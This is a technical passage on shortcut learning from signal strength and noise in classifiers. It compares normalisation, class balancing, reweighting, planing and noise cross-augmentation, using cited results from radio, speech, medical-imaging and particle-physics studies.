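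The formula removes absolute power by fixing the sum of signal and noise power. The signal's share of that total still varies, from 9% at −10 dB to nearly all of it at 100 dB, so the paper's statement that the signal power is fixed while the noise level varies is not quite right. SNR clearly survives the scaling, since one of the training objectives requires the model's SNR estimate to match the true value.

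Luo, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *EMind*, give almost the opposite reason for a similar step. They divide each signal from their 14 training datasets by its maximum magnitude and argue that this helps preserve information about signal strength. If the maximum comes from each example, as the formula suggests, the division removes absolute strength just as unit-power scaling does, because doubling a signal also doubles its maximum and leaves the result unchanged. The claim would hold only if every example were divided by the same maximum.

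Peak scaling preserves how strength varies within an example. It can also create a new link between level and SNR, because noisier recordings have a lower level after scaling. A noise-free signal with constant amplitude has a power of 1 after peak scaling. In 128 complex samples of pure noise, the strongest sample has on average 5.4 times the mean power, so the scaled recording has a power of only about 0.2. Luo and colleagues trained only on signals with an SNR above 6 dB, which limits this effect in their data.

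Other radio papers follow the more common reasoning. *Radio-FM* (2026) divides each sequence by its RMS level to standardise the amplitude. *Hamiltonian-Inspired Attention Mechanism for Scalable RF Transmitter Fingerprinting* (2026) standardises the two components of each complex sample, called I and Q, to remove differences in power between transmitter-receiver pairs. The stated aim is to keep the relative structure of I and Q, which contains the transmitter's fingerprint.

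Normalising I and Q separately, each with its own mean and standard deviation, removes gain but also any constant offset and any difference in power between the two. The offset and the power difference can both result from flaws in a transmitter's hardware, so removing them may discard part of its fingerprint. Dividing I and Q by one shared number would avoid that loss.

### What normalisation costs

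Normalisation discards useful information along with the shortcut. Scaling every clip of emotional speech to the same level removes the effect of microphone distance, but it also removes the real loudness of angry speech. In the Wi-Fi experiments, removing the gain slightly reduced accuracy on the one receiver without automatic gain control. Portner and colleagues conclude that absolute gain carried some useful information there.

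Losing information about signal strength can be worth accepting even when strength is a valid cue. Gao, Yi and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning for Spectrum Sensing*, trained a network to decide whether a transmitter was using a radio band, a task in which extra energy is real evidence. They still removed the energy because it had little effect in their simulations and could obscure the signal's structure, and because a detector that ignores energy should cope better when the background noise changes.

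With 128 samples, their network detected 90% of signals at an SNR of −8.5 dB, with false alarms in about 6% of noise examples. By their formula, a detector that measures only energy would need an SNR of −5.35 dB to match this, even if it knew the noise power exactly. The signals had eight samples per symbol and so filled only a small part of the band. The network could presumably compare occupied and empty frequencies, the same kind of ratio that served as a shortcut in the calculation above. It did much worse on types of modulation unlike those in its training data, whereas the type of modulation would matter less to an energy detector.

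Another drawback of peak scaling is that a single sample can determine the level of the whole recording. Gaussian noise in a recording of 22,050 samples typically peaks at about four times its RMS level. If a loose cable adds one click at 40 times the RMS level, peak scaling makes the rest of the recording about 20 dB quieter. Unit-power scaling makes it only 0.3 dB quieter, and MAD scaling hardly changes it. If such clicks are more common in one class, peak scaling creates a difference in level between the classes that the original recordings did not have.

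Examples without a signal cause a different problem, since scaling amplifies their noise to full strength. A recording with only the receiver's noise of 0.1 units would be amplified 22 dB more than a recording of radio A. Such examples can easily arise when a developer cuts long recordings into short segments, some of which contain only a pause. The network then receives loud noise labelled as a speaker or transmitter, which makes it more likely to learn the noise of that session.

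Normalising a silent segment would mean dividing by zero, so software usually adds a small constant to the divisor. The constant must be much smaller than the level of the weakest recording. If the two are equal, that recording ends up at half the intended level, and some of the original difference in strength remains. The MAD can be zero even when a segment contains a signal, because more than half the samples may be exactly zero, as in a short word surrounded by digital silence.

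## Does balancing signal strength across classes remove the shortcut?

Balancing removes a shortcut based on signal strength if every class occurs at every strength and the developer can measure strength accurately. Unlike normalisation, it also works for shortcuts based on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). It reduces the effective amount of data, because examples from the most common combinations of class and strength have to count for less. It also doesn't remove shortcuts based on nuisance variables that the developer has not balanced.

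### The balance condition

A dataset is balanced if the strength s has the same distribution in every class y:

p(s | y) = p(s) for every y

By Bayes' rule, p(y | s) then equals p(y), so knowing an example's strength does not change the odds of any class. A strength-only baseline can do no better than always predicting the most common class.

Balancing signal strength across classes removes the initial gradient toward the shortcut. In the two-weight example, the initial gradient for strength falls from 2.25 to ½ × 5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, while the gradient for the intended feature stays at 0.5.

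Signal strength can be balanced across classes in level, in SNR or in both together. Scaling every example to unit power balances only the level.

In a balanced dataset, signal strength by itself is not evidence for any one class, but a classifier's output can still depend on it. Weak recordings remain harder to classify, and a classifier may reasonably need clearer evidence when there is more noise.

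### Recording or simulating every combination

The most reliable way to balance a dataset is to plan it before recording. In the example of the two radios, the engineer could record both types at 10 metres and at 40 metres on each of the two days, which takes eight sessions instead of two. Another option is to draw the strength of each example at random, as Morin and colleagues did with the amplitude of each packet in their shielded room.

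A simulation can easily cover every combination of class and SNR. RadioML 2018.01A, a widely used set of simulated radio signals, contains 24 types of modulation at 26 SNR levels from −20 to +30 dB. Each of the 624 combinations has 4,096 examples, for a total of 2,555,904 (Suman and Qu, 2026, *Cross-Validated Cross-Channel Self-Attention and Denoising for Automatic Modulation Classification*). A baseline given only the SNR would therefore be right one time in 24.

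A developer who uses only part of such a grid can lose the balance. Suman and Qu drew a million training examples evenly from all classes and SNR levels, about 1,600 per combination. A random draw would have been almost as balanced, with the count in a typical combination off by about 2%. If the grid had only 20 examples per combination and the developer drew the same share at random, the typical deviation would be 28%.

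A grid balances only the variables on its axes. Burns and colleagues gave every class the same SNR, but their networks still recognised the modulation by distortions from the simulated channel. The grid's SNR range also affects the overall accuracy. Suman and Qu's network was about 98% accurate at its best SNR but 62.6% accurate on average, because the grid includes many levels at which noise hides most of the signal.

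### Subsampling and reweighting

When the recordings already exist, the developer can balance signal strength by selecting or weighting them. Suppose each of two classes has 1,000 recordings, and the signal is strong in 80% of class A and 20% of class B.

Subsampling randomly discards examples until every combination of class and strength has as many examples as the smallest one. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) formally defines this procedure. The smallest combinations here have 200 examples each, so every combination keeps 200, which leaves 400 per class.

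Reweighting keeps every example and multiplies its loss by a weight. For strong and weak examples to count equally within each class, the weights in each group must sum to 500. Each example's weight is therefore 500/800 = 0.625 in the large groups and 500/200 = 2.5 in the small ones.

| Group | Examples | Kept by subsampling | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strong | 800 | 200 | 0.625 | 500 |
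| A, weak | 200 | 200 | 2.5 | 500 |
| B, strong | 200 | 200 | 2.5 | 500 |
| B, weak | 800 | 200 | 0.625 | 500 |

Weighted examples are worth less than the same number of unweighted ones, because a few of them have a large influence. To see how much less, consider the average of some measurement with variance σ². Over n unweighted examples, the average has a variance of σ²/n. With weights w, its variance is σ² × Σw² / (Σw)². Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

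n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 1,000,000 / 1,562.5 = 640

Reweighting therefore leaves each class with the equivalent of 640 examples, compared with 400 for subsampling. In general, if each class has n examples and a share q of them have the class's usual strength, subsampling keeps 2(1 − q)n examples and reweighting leaves the equivalent of 4q(1 − q)n. With 1,000 examples per class and q = 95%, subsampling keeps 100 and reweighting leaves the equivalent of 190. The ratio between the two is 2q, so reweighting always leaves less than twice as many examples as subsampling.

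Giving every group the same total weight is not always best. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) adjusted the weights to improve performance across groups, and the best models were not necessarily trained with equally weighted groups.

### Why weights can lose their effect

Reweighting has a larger effective sample than subsampling, but its effect can fade in neural networks. If a linear classifier can get every training example right, long training leads it to the max-margin solution, which requires the same minimum margin for every example, whether its loss is weighted by 2.5 or 0.625. The loss weights therefore affect the path of training but not the final classifier. Subsampling changes the final classifier because it changes which examples must meet that margin.

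Experiments with deep networks show a similar pattern. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes work by Byrd and Lipton in which the effect of importance weights shrank as training went on. Penalising large network weights and using batch normalisation, which standardises values inside the network, partly restored the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, also found a large effect early in training that later faded. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) concludes from earlier research that importance weights have a noticeable effect in deep networks only when regularisation sufficiently limits how closely the network fits its training data.

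In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared subsampling with reweighting. They began with an artificial task in which the shortcut was four times as large as the intended feature and another 1,200 values were noise. With standard training, the classifier used the shortcut and memorised the exceptions, as in the experiment by Puli and colleagues. With subsampling, it relied on the intended feature. Reweighting also worked, but only if training stopped at the right moment, because accuracy on the worst group fell as training continued.

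They then tested both methods on four standard datasets, including MultiNLI. The task in MultiNLI is to decide how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" are a shortcut for predicting contradiction. Group DRO, the most complex method in the table, shifts weight during training to whichever group currently has the highest loss. The accuracies are for the worst group.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Minutes per pass through the data (average) |
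|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 39 |
| Reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 33 |
| Subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 5 |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 39 |

Subsampling matched reweighting in a fraction of the training time, and group DRO was clearly better than both only on MultiNLI. The Waterbirds result is surprising because subsampling kept only 224 of 4,795 images, as the smallest group has 56. All these networks were pretrained on large image or text datasets. Losing that much data would probably reduce performance more for a network that has to learn radio waveforms from scratch.

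Idrissi and colleagues used validation data with group labels to decide when to stop training and which settings to use. Without those labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points on average, depending on the method. The need for group labels is less of an obstacle for signal strength than for most nuisance variables, because software can measure the level of every recording.

### Planing in particle physics

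Particle physicists have used a finer version of reweighting for years. At a collider, they look for jets, narrow sprays of particles, that come from the decay of a heavy particle. Far more jets come from ordinary quarks and gluons, which form the background. One way to find a new particle is to plot the masses of the jets that a classifier selects and look for a bump. If the classifier selects by mass, the background jets it wrongly accepts also cluster around the expected mass and produce a similar bump. Mass is therefore a nuisance variable, even though it is also real evidence of a heavy particle.

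de Oliveira, Kagan and colleagues (2015), in *Jet-Images*, chose weights that made three variables useless for telling the two kinds of jet apart. They were the mass m, the transverse momentum p_T (momentum across the beam) and τ₂₁, a measure of whether a jet has two cores. Their target was the balance condition for all three at once:

f(m, τ₂₁, p_T | signal) ≈ f(m, τ₂₁, p_T | background)

Networks trained without the weights still separated the weighted jets better than chance, so they had learned more than these variables. A network trained with the weights did significantly better on the same test, because removing the obvious cues had made it use the others more.

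Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, named this technique planing, after the woodworker's plane. They make a histogram of the chosen variable for each class and weight every example in inverse proportion to the height of its bar, which makes both weighted histograms flat. With one bar for strong recordings and one for weak ones, planing gives the weights of 0.625 and 2.5 from the example above.

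Planing was meant to show which information a network uses. In a simulated search, the background was electron–positron pairs produced through a photon, and the signal was pairs produced through a heavier particle that differed from the photon only in mass. A network separated the two with an AUC of 0.989. After planing in mass, a newly trained network had an AUC of 0.494, which is no better than guessing. A second version of the particle also changed the directions of the electron and positron. With this version, a linear classifier still had an AUC of 0.627 after planing in mass. Planing in both mass and a measure of direction reduced that to 0.524.

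The two classes need the same distribution of signal strength, but it doesn't have to be flat. De Oliveira and colleagues weighted the signal class to match the background's momentum distribution. In the example with 1,000 recordings per class, one could weight class A to match class B and leave B unweighted. The weights in A would be 0.25 and 4, which would cut its effective sample size to 308, while B would keep all 1,000. Matching one class to another makes sense when the reference class already has the strengths expected in use.

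### What independence from jet mass costs

*Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers* (Bradshaw, Mishra and colleagues, 2019) compared planing with methods that change the training procedure. The inputs were 11 measurements of a jet's shape and did not include its mass, but an ordinary network still selected background jets with masses close to the signal's. Leaving a nuisance variable out of the input therefore does not prevent the shortcut if the network can reconstruct that variable.

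Shen and colleagues used adversarial training against differences between receivers. For jets, it penalises the classifier whenever a second network can predict the mass from the classifier's output. uBoost applies a similar idea to decision trees, giving more weight in each round to jets in mass ranges where the trees have selected too few. PCA rescaling, another method based on the data, divides the jets by mass and transforms the inputs so that the background has the same variances and correlations at every mass.

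The table shows results for jets with two cores. The last column ranks the methods by how little they distort the background's mass distribution when each rejects the same, fairly large share of background.

| Method | AUC | Training time in seconds | Independence from mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.872 | 409 | 5th |
| PCA rescaling | 0.829 | 421 | 4th |
| uBoost | 0.783 | 1,495 | 3rd |
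| Planing | 0.778 | 406 | 2nd |
| Adversarial training | 0.807 | 49,429 | 1st |

Adversarial training produced classifiers that were more accurate and less dependent on mass than those produced by planing, but it took about 120 times as long. It also requires the developer to choose how heavily to penalise the classifier, and Bradshaw and colleagues tried ten settings. For jets with three or four cores, the two methods distorted the mass distribution about equally.

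Planing lowered the AUC by nearly 11%. At a threshold that keeps half the signal, the planed network let through almost three times as much background as the ordinary one. Part of this loss is intended, because the test jets were not weighted. Mass still helped to identify the signal in them, so a network that does not use mass has to score lower.

Bradshaw and colleagues raise the concern that altering the data could reduce its statistical power, especially for rare masses, though they do not expect it to. Uneven weights always reduce the effective sample size, and the reduction is large when a few rare examples have very high weights.

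### A benchmark on medical images

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared balancing with methods that alter the network's internal features. They used three tasks, each with a different nuisance variable:

- telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with thin or thick handwriting
- detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex
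- detecting drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, with a filter that removed a narrow band of spatial frequencies from some of the images

The filter was meant to simulate noise from image acquisition, so the eye scans come closest to a difference in recording quality. In every training set, the nuisance variable matched the class in 95% of images. The researchers tested each network on the dataset's original test images, on a balanced set, and on an inverted set in which 95% of images had combinations that were rare in training.

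They balanced the training data by oversampling, which means drawing images from the rare combinations repeatedly. This has much the same effect as reweighting. The alternative, feature disentanglement, splits the network's internal description of an image into two parts. One part predicts the class, the other predicts the nuisance variable, and a penalty discourages statistical dependence between them. Distance correlation and mutual information both measure this dependence, but estimating mutual information requires training an additional network.

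Each cell in the table gives the figures for digits, X-rays and eye scans, in that order. The middle column shows how often a simple classifier could recover the nuisance variable from the part of the description meant for the class. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | AUC on the inverted test | Nuisance variable recovered | Minutes of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.88, 0.46, 0.74 | 80%, 85%, 84% | 1, 6, 5 |
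| Balancing | 0.97, 0.84, 0.90 | 84%, 67%, 80% | 1, 2, 6 |
| Adversarial training | 0.96, 0.64, 0.93 | 59%, 69%, 76% | 10, 19, 11 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92, 0.49, 0.88 | 64%, 76%, 77% | 6, 14, 11 |
| Distance correlation and balancing | 0.98, 0.85, 0.98 | 52%, 54%, 55% | 3, 3, 10 |
| Mutual information | 0.98, 0.85, 0.97 | 48%, 52%, 53% | 501, 52, 76 |

Balancing alone accounted for most of the improvement. On the inverted X-ray test, it raised the AUC from 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.84. On the original X-rays, it raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.88. Every method scored 0.98 or 0.99 on the original, unfiltered eye scans, so that test could not have exposed the shortcut.

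Müller and Berens conclude that combining balancing with disentanglement works best. The evidence is strongest on the eye scans, where the combination reached 0.98 on the inverted test with almost no variation between runs, while balancing alone averaged 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.09. On digits and X-rays, the combination was only 0.01 better than balancing alone. Without any balancing, the mutual information method did about as well as the combination, but it took 7 to 170 times as long.

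The middle column shows that after balancing, the network's representation of the image still contained much of the information about the nuisance variable. On digits, a simple classifier could recover the handwriting style from it 84% of the time, slightly more often than after standard training, yet the AUC on the inverted test had risen to 0.97. Achara and colleagues also found that networks can represent a nuisance variable without relying on it. The remaining information could still matter later, for example if someone retrained the last layer on unbalanced data.

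The benefit depended on how strongly the nuisance variable matched the class. On digits, no method helped substantially until the match exceeded 85%, but at 98% the best ones raised the AUC on the inverted test by 0.25 to 0.30. On X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. Standard training in this benchmark also taught the network to predict the nuisance variable as a second task, which ordinary classifiers don't do, so their reliance on the shortcut might differ.

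### Rare and missing combinations

Balancing cannot create combinations of class and signal strength that nobody recorded. In the two-radio example, every type A was near and every type B was far away, so there are no weak type A or strong type B recordings to reweight. The engineer could restrict the dataset to strengths at which both types occur, but this example has no such strengths. Changing the gain of some recordings would fill only the gaps in level.

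A nearly empty group is almost as bad as an empty one. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* describes a collection of skin images in which 50% of the benign growths but only 0.5% of the malignant ones appear with coloured bandages. Among 1,000 malignant images, about five would have a bandage. To make up half of the class's total weight, each would need a weight of 100. The effective sample size would shrink to 20, and the network would train on bandaged malignant growths from only a handful of patients.

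They tested subsampling with only 25 to 200 labelled images from each combination, and compared it with a method that leaves the trained network unchanged. That method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network, to convert the features into a larger set of values that are mostly zero. It then switches off the 1% of these values that correlate most with the shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy for 25 and 200 labelled images per combination.

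| Network and dataset | No correction | Subsampling, 25 | Subsampling, 200 | Switching off features, 25 | Switching off features, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, skin | 33.5% | 27.7% | 58.1% | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 59.0% | 76.2% | 83.3% | 83.6% |
| AlexNet, skin | 38.6% | 45.2% | 66.5% | 52.8% | 58.9% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 53.1% | 72.1% | 41.2% | 50.3% |

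With 25 images per combination, subsampling made ResNet-50 perform worse than no correction. With 200, it helped in every case, and for AlexNet, an older and simpler network, it worked better than switching off features. The test set had only 100 images per combination, so differences of a few points mean little.

### Wide bins and poor measurements

Signal strength is continuous, so sorting recordings into "strong" and "weak" leaves differences within each bin. Suppose the levels of classes A and B follow bell curves, with A's mean two standard deviations above B's. A threshold halfway between the means is right 84% of the time. If a developer splits the recordings at that threshold and balances the classes within each bin, class A's recordings still tend to be stronger than class B's in the same bin. A rule that uses the exact level is then right 73% of the time.

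That rule predicts "A" for very strong recordings, "B" for fairly strong ones, "A" for fairly weak ones and "B" for very weak ones. The best single threshold would score only 62%, so a developer who used a single threshold to check the balance would underestimate the remaining cue. A strength-only baseline should be flexible enough to find such rules. Bins half a standard deviation wide would reduce the baseline's accuracy to about 56%, but they also leave fewer examples in each bin, and some bins may have almost none from one class.

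Measurement error causes a similar problem. If a developer balances a noisy estimate of strength, examples with the same estimate still differ in average true strength between classes. If true strengths within each class and errors follow bell curves, and the errors are random, the share of the original gap between the class averages that remains is v/(1 + v), where v is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of true strength within a class. If the errors vary as much as the true strengths, v is 1, and a gap of 10 dB shrinks only to 5 dB.

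SNR is harder to balance than level because software can calculate a recording's level exactly but can only estimate its SNR. Different estimators gave Schu and colleagues very different SNR values for the same speech recordings. The estimates can also depend on the class itself, as with disordered speech. Balancing them would then create a difference in true SNR between the classes that the original recordings did not have.

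### Several variables at once

Each additional nuisance variable multiplies the number of combinations to balance. Five ranges of strength, four receivers and three types of background noise make 60 combinations per class, so 1,000 examples per class would leave fewer than 17 for each combination. Chang and colleagues expect planing to become harder with many variables, and suggest smoothing the histograms or training a network to compute the weights.

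Balancing each variable separately needs less data, but it can fail completely. Suppose the engineer records type A at 10 metres and type B at 40 metres on Monday, then swaps the distances on Tuesday. Each type now has the same mix of distances and the same mix of days. A network that can recognise the day from its background noise can still get every label right, because a near radio is always an A on Monday and always a B on Tuesday. De Oliveira and colleagues describe the general problem. If X₁ and X₂ are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, then Y = X₁X₂ is independent of each variable alone, even though the two together determine it.

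Signal strength can produce this problem by itself, because SNR combines two powers:

| Class | Signal power | Noise power | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | 20 dB |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 dB |
| B | 10 | 1 | 10 dB |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 10 dB |

If the two kinds of recording are equally common within each class, signal power and noise power each meet the balance condition. A classifier can still identify the class perfectly from the SNR, which is always 10 dB in B and never 10 dB in A. The developer therefore has to balance signal and noise power jointly.

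A network can also use variables that the dataset's designers did not think to balance. Müller and Berens caution that a network may turn to another shortcut once the first stops working. They cite a collection of COVID-19 X-rays in which almost all the positive images came from one source, so annotations, image borders and other traces of that source indicated the diagnosis.

### Selecting a smaller training set

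Developers often train on part of a large dataset to save time, and the choice of examples can strengthen or weaken a shortcut. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests selection methods on ten datasets with known shortcuts. It measures the link between a class y and a nuisance value a by the ratio P(a | y) / P(a), and defines a dataset's bias level as the highest such ratio. In the example with 1,000 recordings per class, the bias level is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and balancing lowers it to 1.

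Some selection methods train a preliminary network and score each example by the network's error on it. On UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which a nearby object usually matches the type of car, the bias level was 1.92 in a random tenth of the images, 2.0 in the tenth with the lowest errors, and 1.54 in the tenth with the highest. The low-error images were those for which the shortcut gave the correct answer, so selecting them removed practically all the images in which the object and car did not match. Discarding every recording that a first model misclassified could remove the strong Bs and weak As in the same way. Methods that score images by their similarity to others barely changed the bias level.

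A lower bias level did not reliably produce a better network. The table shows worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of the data. The balanced selections are as even as the sizes of the smallest groups allow.

| Dataset | Random | Balanced by group | Highest errors | Lowest errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
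| CelebA | 58.9% | 71.1% | 38.3% | 79.0% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 72.0% | 63.0% | 43.2% |

Choosing difficult examples helped on Waterbirds and MetaShift, a set of photographs in which the surroundings are the shortcut, but did harm on the other two datasets. Even balancing by group lowered the worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, whereas Idrissi and colleagues had raised it by more than 10 points by subsampling. It is unclear why the results differ, because the two studies kept different amounts of data and tuned their networks differently.

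Results were least predictable for very small selections. Dharmasiri and colleagues compared selections from Waterbirds and UrbanCars that had the same number of examples from each group, and therefore the same bias level. Picking the most difficult examples within each group gave results similar to or worse than picking at random. The most difficult examples include mislabelled and highly unusual ones, which teach a network little about the class. A developer who subsamples weak recordings of type A should therefore draw them at random rather than favour those on which an earlier model had the highest error.

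## Can added noise remove the shortcut?

Added noise can remove a shortcut based on recording noise if every class ends up with the same mixture of noises at the same SNR. Cross-augmentation aims for this by adding the noise from each class's recordings to the recordings of the other classes. In tests, it almost eliminated the shortcut when the researchers knew the noise exactly, but often only weakened it when they had to estimate the noise.

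### Why the same random noise may not be enough

Developers often add random noise to all their training recordings to make a network more robust. *Wav2Aug* (Dumoulin Bertucci and Ravanelli, 2026) compared nine such changes for speech. When each change was tried alone, adding recorded noise at an SNR between 0 and 10 dB reduced errors the most. The software picks the noise without regard to class.

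This kind of noise can hide a difference in noise level. Suppose the speech has a power of 1 in every recording, and the noise has a power of 0.01 in class A (an SNR of 20 dB) and 0.0001 in class B (40 dB). Adding noise with a power of 0.1 to both raises the total noise power to 0.11 and 0.1001, which lowers the SNRs to 9.6 and 10.0 dB. The gap shrinks from 20 dB to 0.4 dB.

The recordings still contain the original noise, however, and a network can use its type to identify the class. Suppose the noise in class A is a hum that occupies 1% of the frequency range, while the added noise is spread evenly over the whole range. Within that 1%, the added noise has a power of only 0.001 and the hum has 0.01. The hum is 10 dB stronger there, so a network can still detect it. To match the hum in that band, the added noise would need a total power of 1, as much as the speech.

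Adding the same noises to every class works better when the original recordings contain almost no noise. Glüge, Nyfeler and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Low-Cost Drone Detection and Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, recorded drones and their remote controls in a chamber that blocks outside signals and absorbs reflections. They mixed these signals with Gaussian noise or recorded Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and amplifier noise. They also made a class without drones from mixtures of the same noises. Every class covered SNRs from −20 to 30 dB evenly. The networks' accuracy averaged about 93% across classes on held-out examples, and about 80% in a field test with transmitters 110 to 670 metres away across a lake.

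The mixing formula used by Glüge and colleagues still leaves a difference in signal strength between examples with and without a drone. It sets the drone signal's power to 1 only during its bursts, which last a few milliseconds in a 75-millisecond example. At an SNR of 30 dB, a drone example therefore has only a few per cent of the average power of an example without a drone. Glüge and colleagues did not test whether the networks used this difference.

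### Cross-augmentation with two classes

Most developers start with recordings that already contain noise. For such recordings, *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection* (Amiri and Kodrasi, 2024) proposes exchanging noise between the classes, because Schu and colleagues had found that recordings of dysarthric and healthy speakers contain different noise.

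Take one recording of a healthy speaker, with speech s_h and noise n_h, and one of a patient, with speech s_p and noise n_p. Each receives the other's noise, multiplied by a factor α:

Healthy: s_h + n_h + α_h n_p

Patient: s_p + n_p + α_p n_h

Let S and N stand for the powers of speech and noise. Multiplying a noise by α multiplies its power by α². Each noise should have the same strength relative to the speech in both recordings, which gives two equations:

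For the healthy recording's noise: S_h / N_h = S_p / (α_p² N_h), so α_p = √(S_p / S_h)

For the patient recording's noise: S_p / N_p = S_h / (α_h² N_p), so α_h = √(S_h / S_p)

The noise powers therefore cancel, and the factor is the square root of the ratio of the speech powers. If the noises are independent, their powers add. The ratio of total noise power to speech power is then N_h/S_h + N_p/S_p in both recordings, so the overall SNRs match too.

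For example, suppose the healthy speech has a power of 4 and an SNR of 20 dB, and the patient's speech has a power of 1 and an SNR of 40 dB:

| | Healthy speaker | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Speech power | 4 | 1 |
| Original noise power | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| Factor for the added noise | √(4/1) = 2 | √(1/4) = 0.5 |
| Power of the added noise | 2² × 0.0001 = 0.0004 | 0.5² × 0.04 = 0.01 |
| Total noise power | 0.0404 | 0.0101 |
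| Final SNR | 19.96 dB | 19.96 dB |

Both recordings also have the same mix of noise, with 99% of the noise power now coming from the healthy speaker's recording. Matching the noise lowers the SNR of the patient's recording by about 20 dB, but that of the healthy speaker's recording by only 0.04 dB.

Cross-augmentation does not equalise signal strength. The healthy speaker's recording still has four times the total power, a difference of 6 dB, so the developer should also scale each recording after mixing.

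In practice, the developer has to estimate both the noise and the speech power. To estimate the noise, Amiri and Kodrasi used speech-detection software to find the pauses in each recording, then joined the pauses and repeated them to fill the required length. They calculated the speech power by subtracting the noise power from the total power. The method needs recordings with pauses and fairly constant noise, because the estimate excludes sounds that occur only during speech, such as a door slamming.

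### The 2024 experiment

Amiri and Kodrasi tested the method on clean Spanish recordings of 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 healthy speakers. They used three pairs of related background noises, such as a kitchen and a living room, and added one noise from each pair to the healthy speakers' recordings and the other to the patients'.

They trained two classifiers, a convolutional neural network (CNN) and a small network that used the outputs of wav2vec2. During training, they added noise to each recording from a randomly chosen recording of the other group, and chose again on every pass through the data. They then tested the classifiers on noisy recordings, which kept the original link between noise and group, and on clean recordings. The table gives the percentage accuracy on each, in that order, where guessing would score 50%.

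| Classifier | SNR: healthy, patients | Standard training | Cross-augmentation, known noise | Cross-augmentation, estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 20 dB, 20 dB | 99.9, 54.1 | 70.5, 68.3 | 76.3, 67.4 |
| CNN | 40 dB, 40 dB | 84.8, 77.2 | 75.9, 74.6 | 70.8, 69.7 |
| CNN | 20 dB, 40 dB | 99.5, 51.3 | 71.5, 70.3 | 76.7, 68.2 |
| wav2vec2 | 20 dB, 20 dB | 98.1, 70.3 | 78.0, 77.5 | 86.3, 77.3 |
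| wav2vec2 | 40 dB, 40 dB | 82.9, 81.5 | 81.1, 81.2 | 82.5, 82.4 |
| wav2vec2 | 20 dB, 40 dB | 95.5, 53.6 | 78.5, 80.0 | 86.2, 77.6 |

With healthy speech at 20 dB and patients' speech at 40 dB, the standard CNN scored almost perfectly on noisy recordings and close to chance on clean ones. Cross-augmentation narrowed the gap between the two scores to about one point when the noise was known and to 8.5 points when it was estimated.

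The type of noise also differed between the groups in every setting, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of SNR. The CNN did about as badly on clean recordings when both groups had an SNR of 20 dB as when the SNRs differed, so the difference in noise type was enough to create the shortcut. The wav2vec2 classifier's accuracy on clean recordings was lower with unequal SNRs (53.6%) than when both were 20 dB (70.3%), which suggests that it also used the noise level. Testing the effect of SNR alone would require giving both groups the same type of noise at different levels.

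Amiri and Kodrasi found that their estimates of speech power were accurate, so they blame the remaining gap on the noise made by joining and repeating pauses. This may be because repeated noise sounds different from continuous noise. A network might then learn which of the two noises in a recording repeats and use that to identify the group.

Cross-augmentation can also reduce accuracy when the shortcut is weak. With both groups at 40 dB, the standard CNN relied only slightly on the noise. Cross-augmentation lowered its accuracy on clean recordings from 77.2% to 74.6% with known noise and to 69.7% with estimated noise.

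### More than two classes

With more than two classes, the developer has to decide which noise to add to each recording. Amiri, Biswas and colleagues compared three options in *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity* (October 2026). They used 5,531 clips of angry, happy, sad and neutral speech and gave each emotion its own background noise: a kitchen, a park, a meeting or a cafeteria. The SNR was either the same for all four emotions or drawn from the same range, so the cue was the type of noise, not its level.

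The first option adds noise from all the other classes to every clip, using the two-class formula for each noise. Each noise then has the same strength relative to the speech in every clip, so any combination of the noises does too. However, the noise builds up as classes are added. If all C classes start with the same SNR, combining their noises lowers it by 10 × log₁₀(C) decibels. With four classes, the loss is 6 dB, so clips at 10 dB end up at 4 dB. With 24 classes, it would be almost 14 dB.

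The other two options add only one noise at a time, which avoids this build-up. The first draws the noise from a different class, chosen at random on each pass through the data. The second pairs clips of different classes within each training batch and swaps their noises.

The table shows the average accuracy (%) over the four emotions, again first on noisy clips and then on clean ones. Guessing would score 25%, and a network trained and tested on clean clips scored 59.3%.

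| Training | 20 dB | 10 dB | Random, 10–20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.5, 44.2 | 94.4, 28.2 | 88.6, 38.3 |
| All other noises, known | 53.3, 52.3 | 44.7, 45.8 | 50.3, 49.6 |
| All other noises, estimated | 48.0, 47.8 | 50.1, 37.9 | 48.8, 45.4 |
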